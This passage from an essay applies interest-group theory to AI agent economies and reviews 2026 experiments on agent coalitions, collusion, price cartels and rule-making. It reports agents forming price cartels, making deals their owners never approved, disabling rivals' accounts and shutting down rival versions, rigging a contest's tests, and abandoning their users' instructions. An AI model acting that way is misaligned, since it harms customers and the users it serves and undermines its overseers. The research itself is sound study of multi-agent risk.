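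The American economist Gary Becker gave a more general reason to expect opposition to limit waste. *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) models groups that spend resources on political pressure, some to win subsidies and others to avoid the taxes that pay for them. Taxes and subsidies destroy wealth by changing how people behave, a loss economists call deadweight cost. Taxpayers therefore lose more than a dollar for every dollar transferred, while recipients gain less than a dollar, so taxpayers have more reason to fight over each dollar. The waste usually grows faster than the transfer, so their resistance strengthens as the transfer gets larger.

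Here is a simplified example. Once a transfer has reached T credits, one more credit costs the payers 1 + T/100 and is worth 1 − T/100 to the recipients. The transfer stops growing when the two sides exert equal pressure. If they are equally good at lobbying, it never starts, because the payers always have more at stake. If the recipients are twice as effective, it stops when

2(1 − T/100) = 1 + T/100,

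which gives about 33 credits. If the method of transfer is twice as wasteful, so that T/50 replaces T/100, it stops at about 17.

Becker concluded that wasteful policies should lose to less wasteful ones. Lobbying could even correct market failures, because when a rule creates more wealth than it costs, the winners gain more than the losers lose and so have more reason to lobby. According to den Hertog, Becker's theory, unlike Olson's, implies that competition between groups needn't harm growth or productivity, as long as the groups are similar in size and equally good at exerting pressure.

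That condition is hard to meet. In Becker's own theory, small groups can still win transfers from large ones, because spreading the cost over many people makes each person's loss small and the total waste lower. This may explain why countries with few farmers tend to subsidise them while countries with many tend to tax them. An agent that loses a hundredth of a credit a day won't resist unless resisting costs less than that, even if it could organise easily.

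The losers also have to know they are losing. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, give an example from Tullock in which a city helps its bus drivers by running nearly empty buses. Paying the drivers more would waste less, but taxpayers would notice. An agent that read the city's whole budget might notice the waste from the buses too. But Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to respond to capable agents by obscuring prices in more sophisticated ways, and coalitions could do the same with rules.

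### What Becker's model leaves out

Becker's most serious omission is spending on political pressure. Hillman and Ursprung point out that he left it out of the social costs of redistribution, although he recognised that rival groups would all gain if they all cut it. In a Tullock contest, total spending rises with the number of rivals. Cheaper messages don't reduce it, because each rival sends more of them.

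Tullock thought that free riding inside groups helped explain why real rent-seeking seemed smaller than his theory predicted. If agents overcame free riding, the eight could resist the morning rule more easily, but every group could also compete more easily for the next privilege. The economy as a whole would gain only if the waste prevented was larger than the extra spending on these contests.

Organising is also unlikely to become equally easy for everyone. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. In *Reform for Sale*, Lefebvre and Martimort criticise what they call the "Chicago-like" view of lobbying because it ignores free riding and doesn't explain why some groups stay inactive. In their model, when two groups compete head-to-head, the weaker one may stay out. The stronger group would then face none of the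 resistance that Becker's result depends on.

Groups may also prefer wasteful policies because they protect the group's power. In *Inefficient Redistribution*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) consider farmers who could receive either cash or a higher price for their crops. Cash for current farmers would waste less, but higher prices persuade more people to stay in farming or take it up. If the farmers' influence depends on their numbers, and nobody can guarantee future payments, they may choose the higher prices to keep their political power. Similarly, the morning bloc might prefer a rule that reserves cheap hours for agents running an outdated test program. The rule would waste machine time but give members a reason to stay and keep voting together.

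Acemoglu and Robinson also found that redistribution may be more wasteful when people can easily move between industries, because it takes more to keep them in place. Agents can change tasks much faster than farmers can change occupations, so this could be a serious problem in an agent economy. Commitments that bind future rule-makers would help, since a group's members could then accept cash without having to keep the group large. But Acemoglu (2010), in *Institutions, Factor Prices and Taxation*, cautioned that better ways of transferring wealth can make political power more valuable and so intensify the struggle for it.

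Payments to drop harmful rules could also encourage threats. If the eight agents pay the four to give up the morning rule, another group has a reason to propose an equally harmful rule and wait for an offer. Den Hertog describes a related theory in which politicians extract concessions from firms by threatening them with costly laws, and encourage firms to organise because organised groups are easier to pressure.

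Few studies have directly tested Becker's assumption about competing groups. In *Do interest groups compete?*, Ando examined lobbying over additions to the US endangered species list. The groups responded to costs and benefits, as Becker would expect, but the results did not support the idea that pressure from one group changes how much another exerts. The study covers one policy and has limited data on what the groups did, so it leaves open whether AI agents would respond to each other more closely.

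Organising might not stay cheap. Shahidi and colleagues describe how AI-written job applications can flood employers and make it harder to choose the right candidate. A scheduler that received a well-argued petition from every agent every hour would have the same problem. It might respond by charging for petitions, much as Shahidi and colleagues expect some platforms to charge for posts. If a petition cost 5 credits, the four agents would pay to defend their rule, because each has 25 credits a day at stake. An agent that stood to lose 1 credit would stay silent, so small groups with a lot to gain would regain their advantage.

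## Experiments in which AI agents formed coalitions

Easy communication would let AI agents organise, but they may not do so. Several experiments published in 2026 had agents compete for something scarce and recorded the deals they made. The groups that made these deals count as distributional coalitions only if they last and gain at others' expense. Such coalitions also usually exclude outsiders.

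### Five coding agents and one machine

The shared-computer example used so far is a simplified version of SCARCE, the experiment by Kumar and colleagues. Five agents each work on their own programming tasks, up to four in a row. In each task, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but can't take apart. Running the copy is the only way to learn exactly what the program does. The best model on the public leaderboard fully solves only 4.5% of these tasks, so an agent can nearly always use more machine time.

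In the basic version, every agent starts with 1,000 credits and has 25 minutes for each task. Time spent waiting in the queue counts toward the 25 minutes, but time spent negotiating doesn't, because agents sometimes avoided negotiating when it did. A cap on the length of each request stops any agent from buying the whole session at once.

A round follows the pattern described earlier, with an extra step in which agents justify their requests. One round that Kumar and colleagues reproduce, with agents here called A to E, went like this:

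1. In their declarations, all five asked to go first for 120 seconds. A bid 500 credits, B, C and D bid 250 each, and E bid 220. Everyone could see the bids.
2. Each agent gave its reasons, which the others could read. Since the requests were identical, the only real dispute was over how to break the tie at 250.
3. In private messages, B proposed going second, with C third. E offered to rank C second instead, which would cost E nothing, if C would support E in a later round. A offered C its vote too. C accepted B's plan, and B promised to favour C next time if their bids were close.
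4. Each agent submitted a ballot with a complete schedule.

The plan put D fourth, behind two agents that had bid the same amount. D lost nothing by this, because it would also have been fourth if the tie had been broken by the order in which the agents joined the queue. But B has already promised to favour C if C and D tie again in the next round, so the deal could later put D, which is not part of it, at a disadvantage. Each extra 120-second slot D waits uses up 8% of its time for the task.

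### Which models made deals that lasted

Kumar and colleagues tested eight models and used three language models to sort the rounds into 21 kinds of behaviour. A round counts as coalition formation if agents explicitly agree on something for the future, such as taking turns for the rest of the task. Loyalty means passing up a better option, and exclusion means favouring a partner over others with equal claims; these are the two signs of a bloc mentioned earlier. The table gives the percentage of rounds in a single task that showed each behaviour. GLM models come from Z.ai and Kimi models from Moonshot AI, both Chinese companies.

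| Model | Coalition formation | Coalition loyalty | Exclusionary coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 27% | 6% | None recorded |
| GLM-5.2 | 16% | 9% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14% | 11% | 2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |

Three of the four models in the last row are small or cheap, but Kimi-K2.6 was its developer's flagship until Kimi-K3 replaced it. It is also larger than either GLM model, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Reasoning time doesn't explain it either. When Kumar and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Luna reason for longer, it used more varied bargaining strategies but still formed no coalitions. They expect coalition-forming to become more common, since it appears mainly in recent frontier models.

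This definition of a coalition is much looser than Olson's. Two agents that agree to take turns when their bids tie would meet it, even if nobody else waits longer as a result. GLM-5.3 formed coalitions most often, but the judges found no exclusionary ones in its rounds. In the other three models, exclusion appeared in 2% to 6% of rounds. Most of the recorded deals therefore resemble ordinary cooperation more than the morning bloc.

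A deal can also take from others without excluding anybody. Kumar and colleagues compare bid rotation, in which bidders take turns winning so that they don't have to outbid one another, with a standing agreement to alternate. If the credits were real money, such an agreement would reduce what the machine's operator earns.

The percentages are also based on rounds, not groups, so one pair that renews its deal ten times could raise the figure as much as ten different pairs would. We therefore can't tell from the results how many coalitions existed at any moment, or whether new ones formed faster than old ones broke up.

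Coalitions may also harm the owners of their member agents. One agent that had given up a slot to keep a promise reasoned that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". No owner had approved the promise, though the agent's owner might agree with this reasoning, because a reputation for keeping promises may get the agent better slots later.

Kumar and colleagues have not established whether these deals help or harm the group. To find out, they would have to relate the deals to missed deadlines, progress on the tasks and each agent's share of machine time, and compare the results with those of a central scheduler. Even a deal that favours two agents could leave all five better off if it saved enough time arguing. SCARCE provides good evidence that agents make deals that carry over from one round to the next, some evidence that these deals occasionally exclude other agents,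 and almost no evidence about how much they redistribute.

The clearest parallel outside an experiment is the incident at OpenAI, where agents also pressed one another to keep commitments. Kumar and colleagues caution, however, that accounts reconstructed afterwards can't show when such arrangements formed or what sustained them.

### What happened without memory

Kumar and colleagues varied how long GLM-5.3 agents could remember their dealings. When the agents remembered earlier rounds, they formed coalitions in 27% of rounds, returned favours in 18%, showed loyalty to a coalition in 6%, and showed concern for reputation in 6%. When their memory lasted only one round, they did none of these things.

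An agent can't return a favour it doesn't remember, but it could still propose taking turns in future, so the fall in coalition formation is more informative. Kumar and colleagues infer that agents propose such deals only when they expect a long-term benefit, and don't use the language of alliances just out of habit. This fits Olson's first premise, that interests have to last.

The 27% figure comes from a single task, so remembering earlier rounds of that task seems to be enough for coalitions to form, although Kumar and colleagues write in places that coalitions need memory that carries over between tasks. Wiping an agent's notes at the end of each job might therefore come too late to prevent them. However, the result comes from one model, and erasing memory is different from replacing a partner. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) examines how replacing a partner affects collusion.

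### Alliances that turned into bidding wars

Most coalitions in SCARCE weakened over time, although they should have become stronger if they worked as Olson described. As a run went on, agents relied less on favours and loyalty and more on outbidding each other. Between the first and last quarters of a run, the median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits with GLM-5.3 and from 300 to 875 with Kimi-K3.

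No agent came to dominate the queue either. Kumar and colleagues measured this for GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in a version where agents couldn't change their bids during a round. The most successful agent took between 25% and 28% of first places, compared with 20% if all five agents had won equally often. Winning one round didn't noticeably improve an agent's chances in the next.

The design of the experiment may explain part of the decay. After each task, agents write a report on what went wrong, which encourages them to drop any strategy that didn't complete the task. No model completed its first task, so an agent might have abandoned a useful alliance. The run also ends after at most four tasks, and promises of future support are worth less if agents know the end is near. Coalitions might last longer in an economy where agents usually succeed and expect to keep meeting.

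Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a wealth advantage would become permanent. They gave one agent 1,500 credits and the other four 1,000 each. With GLM-5.3, the richer agent won first place in 45% of the rounds it entered while it had more than two thirds of its budget, but in only 11% once it had less than a third left. Its early bids averaged 472 credits, which left it able to afford an average of only 81 later.

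GPT-5.6 Luna managed its money much better. Its richer agent won 84% of rounds when it had most of its budget left and 53% when it had less than a third, which was rare. Luna formed no coalitions, so the most durable advantage in the experiment came from money alone. The fall from 45% to 11% is therefore evidence of one model's spending habits, not of a general tendency for privileges to fade. It isn't direct evidence about coalitions either, because the experimenters supplied the extra credits and no group had to win or defend them.

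Rules were more persistent than alliances in the version of the experiment where agents could revise their bids during a negotiation. The share of behaviour that involved making or citing a rule rose from 33% in the first task to 48% in the second and 73% in the third. Kumar and colleagues suggest that agents used established rules to avoid the burden of repeated haggling. When bids were fixed, the share fell from 48% to 37%.

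One such rule broke ties in favour of the lower task number. An agent proposed it as a neutral method that everyone could apply without discussion, and in another excerpt an agent cites it as established practice. An agent keeps its task number until it finishes the task, so until then it would win every tie with a rival whose number is higher. A rule can therefore give an agent a lasting advantage even if no coalition defends it.

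Agents don't always exploit such opportunities. In one round with Kimi-K3, two agents tied at 1,000 credits, and one offered the other first place because it was more senior. The senior agent declined, arguing that seniority was the weakest tie-breaking convention and that its rival had the shorter job and the tighter deadline.

### A private channel between colleagues

SCARCE gives each agent its own task, so its agents have separate interests from the start. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents on the same team, which are told to do what is best for the whole team. The agents divide up software tickets, move patients and supplies between hospitals, or schedule meetings. The researchers open a private channel between two randomly chosen agents and compare the results with those of an otherwise identical team that has only a public channel. They describe the private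 channel neutrally, without suggesting that the pair use it against anyone.

The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's average regret. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. If the pair averages 2 points of regret and the other agents average 5, the pair has an advantage of 3. A language model also read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

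Across 19 models, the private channel raised the collusion score by an average of 0.51 points. The increase was statistically clear but small, since a score of 1 means only "very weak hints" of collusion. The pair's advantage rose by an average of 0.31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on what the pair gained. The advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, which is about what chance would produce.

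GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. Nakamura and colleagues ran it 50 times instead of ten and found that the channel increased the pair's advantage by 2.18 points. But the lower bound of the confidence interval was 0.07, and they had chosen this model because it already looked unusual. Larger models generally gained less from the channel than smaller ones, but in SCARCE the newer frontier models made the most deals. This may be because SCARCE's agents had something to win from each other, while those in Colosseum were instructed to serve a shared goal.

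Coalitions gained more often when the researchers told the pair to maximise their combined reward. With that instruction, the pair's advantage increased in 15 of the 19 models, and the collusion score rose by at least one point in 15. In the hospital setting, one agent distributes scarce supplies and the others run departments such as surgery and radiology. How much a coalition could gain, and at whose expense, depended heavily on which agents belonged to it. Coalitions that included the supplier usually did better than the other agents, while the team as a whole did about as well as normal. Coalitions of departments were less successful, and some lowered the team's results.

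This supports Olson's third premise, that a group needs something to capture. Members could shift rewards to themselves when they controlled a bottleneck, but not when they could only talk privately. It also shows why total output is a poor test for coalitions. When the supplier belonged to the coalition, someone looking only at the team's overall result could not have seen that some members were gaining at the expense of others.

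The coalitions were often badly organised, even though their members could easily message each other. In the software setting, Nakamura and colleagues had members try to influence other agents by claiming authority or offering favours. In the worst cases, this made the coalition's regret more than two and a half times as large, because its members went after the same attractive ticket and got in each other's way. Pairs told simply to maximise their joint reward also did better than pairs given aggressive instructions to deceive. Some agents planned to collude but didn't follow through, even when they could choose their tickets before anyone else.

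Colosseum shows that agents can redistribute within a team when told to, and that a private channel alone doesn't reliably lead them to do so. It can't show whether such a group would last, because the researchers chose its members and the agents made each set of decisions only once. The researchers also used the same model for every agent in most teams.

### Sellers that keep prices high

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that earlier pricing studies used simple learning programs, which often needed long training and which competitors might be able to exploit. In 2024, researchers found that language models could keep prices above the competitive level without such training. Others found that firms run by language models could divide markets between them. In that experiment, each firm decided how much of several products to sell. The firms had persistent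 memory but could not talk to each other, and each came to specialise in some products and leave the rest to its rivals. *Institutional AI* (2026) later repeated the experiment to test enforced rules.

Later work has narrowed the conditions under which the pricing result holds. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which all sellers offer the same product and the cheapest one gets every customer. Competition in such a market should push prices down almost to cost. Most ordinary learning programs do reach that level, although some need millions of rounds.

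The language models' behaviour depended on how the researchers deployed them. Agents that set a single price every round and could see their rivals' full price history kept prices high when they played against each other. Other agents worked from summaries and chose a probability for each possible price, updating these probabilities only every 25 rounds. When these agents played each other, prices fell towards the competitive level. Against ordinary learning programs, these agents earned more by undercutting slower rivals, so using a language model can also make a market more competitive.

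When Bichler and colleagues mixed different kinds of agents, some markets settled into a pattern in which one agent kept its price high and the other learned how far to undercut it to win the customers. Now and then the first agent briefly cut its price to win some of them back. Both prices could stay above cost for a long time without any agreement between the agents.

Sellers can have a reason to keep prices high even without a formal group or any promises. Suppose three sellers charge the same high price and split a profit of 90 credits a round, so each gets 30. A seller that undercuts the others takes almost all 90 once, but then earns nothing if they respond with a permanent price war. Let d be the value today of a credit earned next round. Keeping the price high is then worth 30 + 30d + 30d² + … = 30/(1 − d) to each seller. This is more than 90 when d is greater than two thirds, so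 sellers that value future profits this much do better by keeping their prices high.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that agents must be patient to sustain this kind of pricing, and that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents. In a real market, one impatient seller could start a price war. High prices among copies of one model are therefore weaker evidence about markets where each seller chooses its own agent.

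Agents can also make explicit agreements quickly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

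The agreement on minimum prices is a cartel that takes money from customers. The price matching is harder to classify, because copies of the same model often behave alike without intending to cooperate. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time gave their part of the project the same name. This similarity can also break up cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

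These pricing experiments provide the clearest evidence of redistribution, since high prices move income from buyers to sellers. They provide little evidence of exclusion, because the sellers face no newcomers that a cartel might try to keep out. Market division comes closer to exclusion, because each firm leaves some products to its rivals, but no firm had to stop an outsider from selling those products.

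### Shutting out rivals and setting the terms

Agents can exclude others without forming a coalition. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same program and told each to convert it into a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. They soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them, and began disabling each other's accounts and running scripts that shut down rival versions. In many runs, one agent won by locking the others out. Such an agent gains at others' expense, but it acts alone and by force, so it doesn't have to overcome free riding.

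More recent models usually ended the conflict, and 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several of these runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest to see whose version performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions.

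This comes closer to capturing a rule than anything in the pricing experiments, because an interested party helped choose the contest terms that determined who would control the program. But only one agent benefited, and it had to win only once. A distributional coalition would have to keep such a rule in force against agents that wanted to change it.

Few experiments let agents do that. SCARCE's agents could invent tie-breaking rules but couldn't change the auction itself or vote to bar a rival from the machine. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, a survey by Han, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that simulated economies whose institutions develop from within are still rare. A real test of the morning bloc would let agents change the official rules and then bring in newcomers with a reason to challenge them.

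## Rigidity in simulated economies of AI agents

The bargaining experiments show that agents make deals, but they don't test how well an economy full of such deals adapts to change. Several simulations published in 2026 come closer to testing this, because researchers changed something the agents depended on or let the agents change their own rules. The agents often adapted badly, but coalitions seem to explain little of their poor adaptation.

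### When slow adjustment counts as sclerosis

An outdated rule is a sign of institutional sclerosis only if some group gains a rent from it and acts to keep it, for instance by voting against change or paying others to do so. A group that does nothing to keep the rule may still benefit from it by luck.

Suppose the twelve agents on the shared computer need a 70% majority, or nine votes, to adopt a new timetable. A faster machine arrives, but only eight agents vote for the new timetable, so it fails. If the four opponents are the agents that hold the morning hours, this looks like sclerosis. If only one of them holds morning hours and the other three lose from the old timetable, it looks more like caution or habit. The computer is used equally badly in both cases, but buying out the morning bloc would help only in the first.

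Even the first result wouldn't prove that the four had organised, because people can block a change by each voting in their own interest, as Krusell and Ríos-Rull showed. The three possible causes to distinguish are therefore shared habit, separate self-interest and an organised coalition.

### A town where demand rose and prices didn't

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates a tourist district in Nepal with 100 AI agents. The agents work shifts and buy food, and some own businesses and can set their prices and wages. The software tracks every rupee. In separate two-week runs, the researchers varied the number of tourists arriving each hour.

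| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any trade | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per trading business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | No clear change |

When twelve times as many tourists arrived, more businesses traded and each earned more, but they kept the extra money. Wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Only about a dozen of 3,981 menu items changed price. Agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times in a typical run, out of some 28,000 tool calls.

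Business owners gained from flat wages, so wages meet the first condition for sclerosis. But owners probably lost by keeping their own menu prices unchanged, since a café with three times the revenue could presumably have charged more. A cartel of café owners would have raised prices, so it is hard to attribute the unchanged prices to a coalition.

The agents also had little chance to organise. Between 94% and 97% of their invitations to talk failed, mostly because the platform limited the number of simultaneous conversations. All 1,413 attempts to accept an invitation failed too. The town therefore shows that an agent economy can be rigid when its agents can barely talk to each other, but not what would have happened if the owners had been free to form a trade association.

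Regmi and colleagues caution that prices were sticky partly because of how the simulation was set up. The town began with a full menu at fixed prices, and nothing prompted owners to review them. The researchers suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, but did not test this. If a reminder were enough to make wages change, the cause of the wage rigidity would be inattention.

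### Unspent cash and fixed ranks

Money could also fail to circulate because businesses kept it from reaching workers. To test this, Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents one day into a run and compared them with the other 80. The gift was about a fifth of what the median agent owned. Thirteen simulated days later, the 20 agents still had 96.7% of it.

The spending records gave nearly the same result. The 20 agents spent about 200 rupees more than the others, or 4% of the gift, and the difference could have been due to chance. Human households typically spend between 20% and 50% of a windfall. The result suggests that agents were slow to respond even when nobody controlled their access to the money, though thirteen days is a short time.

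The agents' wealth ranks hardly changed in two weeks, but they changed slowly in longer runs, which a two-week study would have missed. The correlation between an agent's starting rank and its final rank was 0.964 after two weeks, 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26, where 1 would mean that every agent kept its place. The share of agents that moved to a different fifth of the wealth distribution rose from 21% to 45% and then 46% over the same periods.

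Olson's argument implies that ranks should change more slowly as a society ages. The falling correlation with starting ranks doesn't contradict this, because it would fall as long as any ranks kept changing. If the correlation had been multiplied by 0.964 every two weeks, as it was in the first two, it would have been about 0.80 after 12 weeks and 0.62 after 26. The actual figures are higher, so the ranks seem to have changed more slowly over time.

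That slowdown could mean that positions hardened, or equally that lasting differences, such as who owns a business, limited how far the ranks could change. The data can't show which, because they come from nine runs at two weeks, four at 12 weeks and only one at 26.

### The same town without memory, or with another model

Regmi and colleagues found no detectable effect on the economy when they removed the tools that let agents write, search and reflect on memories. Replacing the agents' model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome they compared. The median agent was 23% poorer, and 62% more agents moved to a different fifth of the wealth distribution.

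Agents in SCARCE stopped forming coalitions when they couldn't remember earlier rounds, so removing memory should have made the town less rigid if coalitions were the cause. It didn't, which suggests that the rigidity comes from habits the agents share because they run on the same model. If that model rarely changes prices, prices will rarely change anywhere in the town, even if the agents don't coordinate.

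The evidence for this contrast is limited. The memory test used six matched pairs of runs, so it could have missed a modest effect, and agents that could hardly talk had few deals to remember. The model comparison covered wealth and tool use but not how often agents changed prices. gpt-oss-20b also failed at economic tasks about twice as often as Qwen3.8-27B, so some of the difference between them may come from gpt-oss-20b's lower competence.

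### Conventions that nobody profits from

Agents can also get stuck because each one expects the others to carry on as before. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 agents played a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly paired agents each chose a name from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five interactions and was not told that it belonged to a population.

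With three of the four models tested, nearly all the agents were using the same name within about 15 rounds and kept using it indefinitely. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. Some names won more often than others even when agents showed no preference in their first choice, so testing a single agent would not have revealed which names the group would favor.

No group gains from such a convention, because a match earns the same points whatever the name. But the convention could still block an improvement. Suppose a new name earned 150 points for a match, and a fraction q of the agents already used it. An agent choosing the new name would expect 150q − 50(1 − q) points, and an agent keeping the old one would expect 100(1 − q) − 50q. The new name is the better choice only when q is above three sevenths, or about 43%. Below that, each agent would lose by switching alone, even though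 everyone would gain if all switched together.

Conventions can change without anyone being bought out, though. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a rival name and measured how many it took to convert the rest. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the names. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) compares this with 25% in experiments with people. One population running on Llama 3.1 switched conventions without any such agents.

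How firmly a convention holds also depends on its rival. In a later study, *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) report a pair of conventions for which 3% of agents were enough to cause a switch in one direction, while the reverse took more than 63%. These differences appeared although nobody stood to lose anything, whereas a coalition's rule should be harder to change the more its members would lose.

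The social scientists Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the naming game from their training data and reproduced the known result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that a model replaying a known game would stick to the winning name, so small groups could not have overturned it. This is a good reply about the reversals, but it is less decisive about the initial agreement, since repeating a choice that has just worked is an obvious strategy whether or not a model's training data included the game.

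A convention can also be harmful from the start. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studied nine models and reports that conformity can trap a population in a bad shared position even if each agent behaves well alone. The population can stay there for a very long time without any group defending that position.

### Populations that vote on their own rules

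In *Emergence World*, Akkil and colleagues let agents amend a written constitution, so the simulation resembles politics more closely than the town or the naming game does. An amendment needs the support of 70% of all agents. Agents must spend credits to recharge, and they die if they run out of energy. The five worlds began with the same rules and roles and differed only in the models behind the agents.

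| Model behind the agents | Alive after 15 days (of 10) | New articles | Share of votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | Between 55% and 85% |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 15 | Close to 55% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | High, on few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | No votes cast |

The two worlds that died out failed in different ways. The Grok agents punched and robbed each other, burned each other's buildings, and were all dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, and none of them blocked a reform, because none ever voted on the proposals put to them.

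The Claude agents had the opposite habit. On the first day they passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactive agents, a reputation system and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Olson's ninth implication is that regulation grows more complex as coalitions accumulate, and here regulation grew very fast. But 98% support is not what one would expect from coalitions fighting over shares. It looks more like a strong tendency to agree, because the agents voted this way even though their instructions told them not to vote for everything.

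The figure may exaggerate how much the Claude agents agreed. The software counts the proposer's vote automatically, so a proposal passed as soon as six more agents backed it. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of 5.7 per proposal. If voting closed when a proposal passed, up to three opponents could have gone unrecorded on each one.

Some of the redistribution came from the designers. In its role description, they instructed the agent that proposed the tax on inactivity to push for taxes and penalties and to make doing nothing expensive. A rule like this can transfer wealth between groups even if no group formed to demand it.

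Alliances are harder to judge. Agents could label their relationships with each other, and the Gemini agents labelled 43 of 90 possible links, more than in any other world. But the labels include "rival" as well as friendlier terms, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean many allies. Agents often tried to trade favours for votes, and the Grok agents made about 25 such offers in their short lives. But across all five worlds, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed trades, and in one of them the recipient gave the money back.

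The mixed world shows how a voting rule can cause rigidity by itself. If the 70% threshold counts only living agents, then once three were left, every change needed all three votes and any one agent could block it. Approval didn't guarantee action either. The agents voted to create a new member and spent days preparing to welcome it, but it never appeared.

Akkil and colleagues describe one representative run per world, and they used cheaper models instead of each company's best. They say that repeated runs had broadly the same outcomes. More importantly for this question, they counted new articles but not repeals, and removing an old article that somebody profits from is much harder than adding a new one.

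### Who votes against a rescue

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) recorded which agents would lose from a proposed law and how they voted. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven fish a round and drops out for good if it runs short and has no savings. The agents write laws as short programs, which run every round once a majority approves them.

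When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75% when agents could make laws, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, the share rose only from zero to 2.5% with laws.

The agents could think of remedies. Across all settings, they proposed 2,171 laws and passed 531. About 17% of the proposals would have removed a named agent from the group so that the others could eat, and 1.6% of those passed. Refusing to expel a colleague is not rent-seeking, and many people would refuse too. But we can use the votes to tell whether agents resist change out of self-interest or habit.

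In the harshest setting, agents facing removal voted for these laws only 6% of the time, and agents who would have stayed did so only 18% of the time. Self-interest may explain the 12-point difference, but most of the opposition came from a reluctance that both groups shared. If self-interest alone had blocked the laws, the agents who would have stayed would have supported them.

Self-interest was much stronger in some models. Qwen 3.5 122B supported its own proposals 85% of the time when the law turned out to remove another agent, but only 3% of the time when it removed the proposer.

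Votes also depended on how a law was presented. The same removal law won 8% of votes when a preview named the agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. Researchers who compare votes before and after a rule change therefore need to keep the ballot's wording the same, or they may mistake an effect of wording for an effect of the voters' interests.

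Conflict fell when Rehm gave the group a shared reserve of 100 fish, and the success rate in the harshest setting rose from 2.5% to 27.5%. Agents almost stopped proposing removals and voted to share out the reserve instead.

### Power over scarce work

Coalitions have more reason to form when a position carries power. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) ran simulated worlds of six agents for up to 25 days. Agents spend energy to stay active and can earn it only by solving one of three cybersecurity tasks offered each day. They can also send each other energy, make promises and elect a leader. Agents made 86 energy transfers across 12 worlds with tasks, but none in a test world without tasks, where they exchanged 83 messages.

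In half of those 12 worlds, the elected leader decided who got the day's tasks. In the other half, the leader had only a title, and the software assigned tasks at random. Where the leader had real power, inequality in work and energy was 0.085 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaders gave themselves more of the work. But those worlds also had about 2.7 fewer days on which no one assigned the tasks, and the longest time any agent went without work was a day and a half shorter. A leader's gain therefore doesn't prove harm to everyone else, because a leader who profits from the position can still make the economy run better.

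Agents competed for work even without the threat of dying. In four further worlds, Zhang and Shang made energy purely symbolic, so running out had no effect. Transfers fell to one, from 41 in comparable worlds, but agents still contested 89 elections, promised each other tasks 36 times and completed five exchanges of a vote for a task.

On half of the days in these worlds, work went to agents that had already had more of it than those passed over. That share was 35 percentage points higher than in the comparable worlds, although leadership was less concentrated in one agent. A bloc would produce this kind of persistent advantage under changing leaders, but five completed exchanges seem too few to explain it, and leaders may have preferred agents with a record of solving tasks. The longest exclusions were also almost four days longer, but agents that can't die have more time to be excluded.

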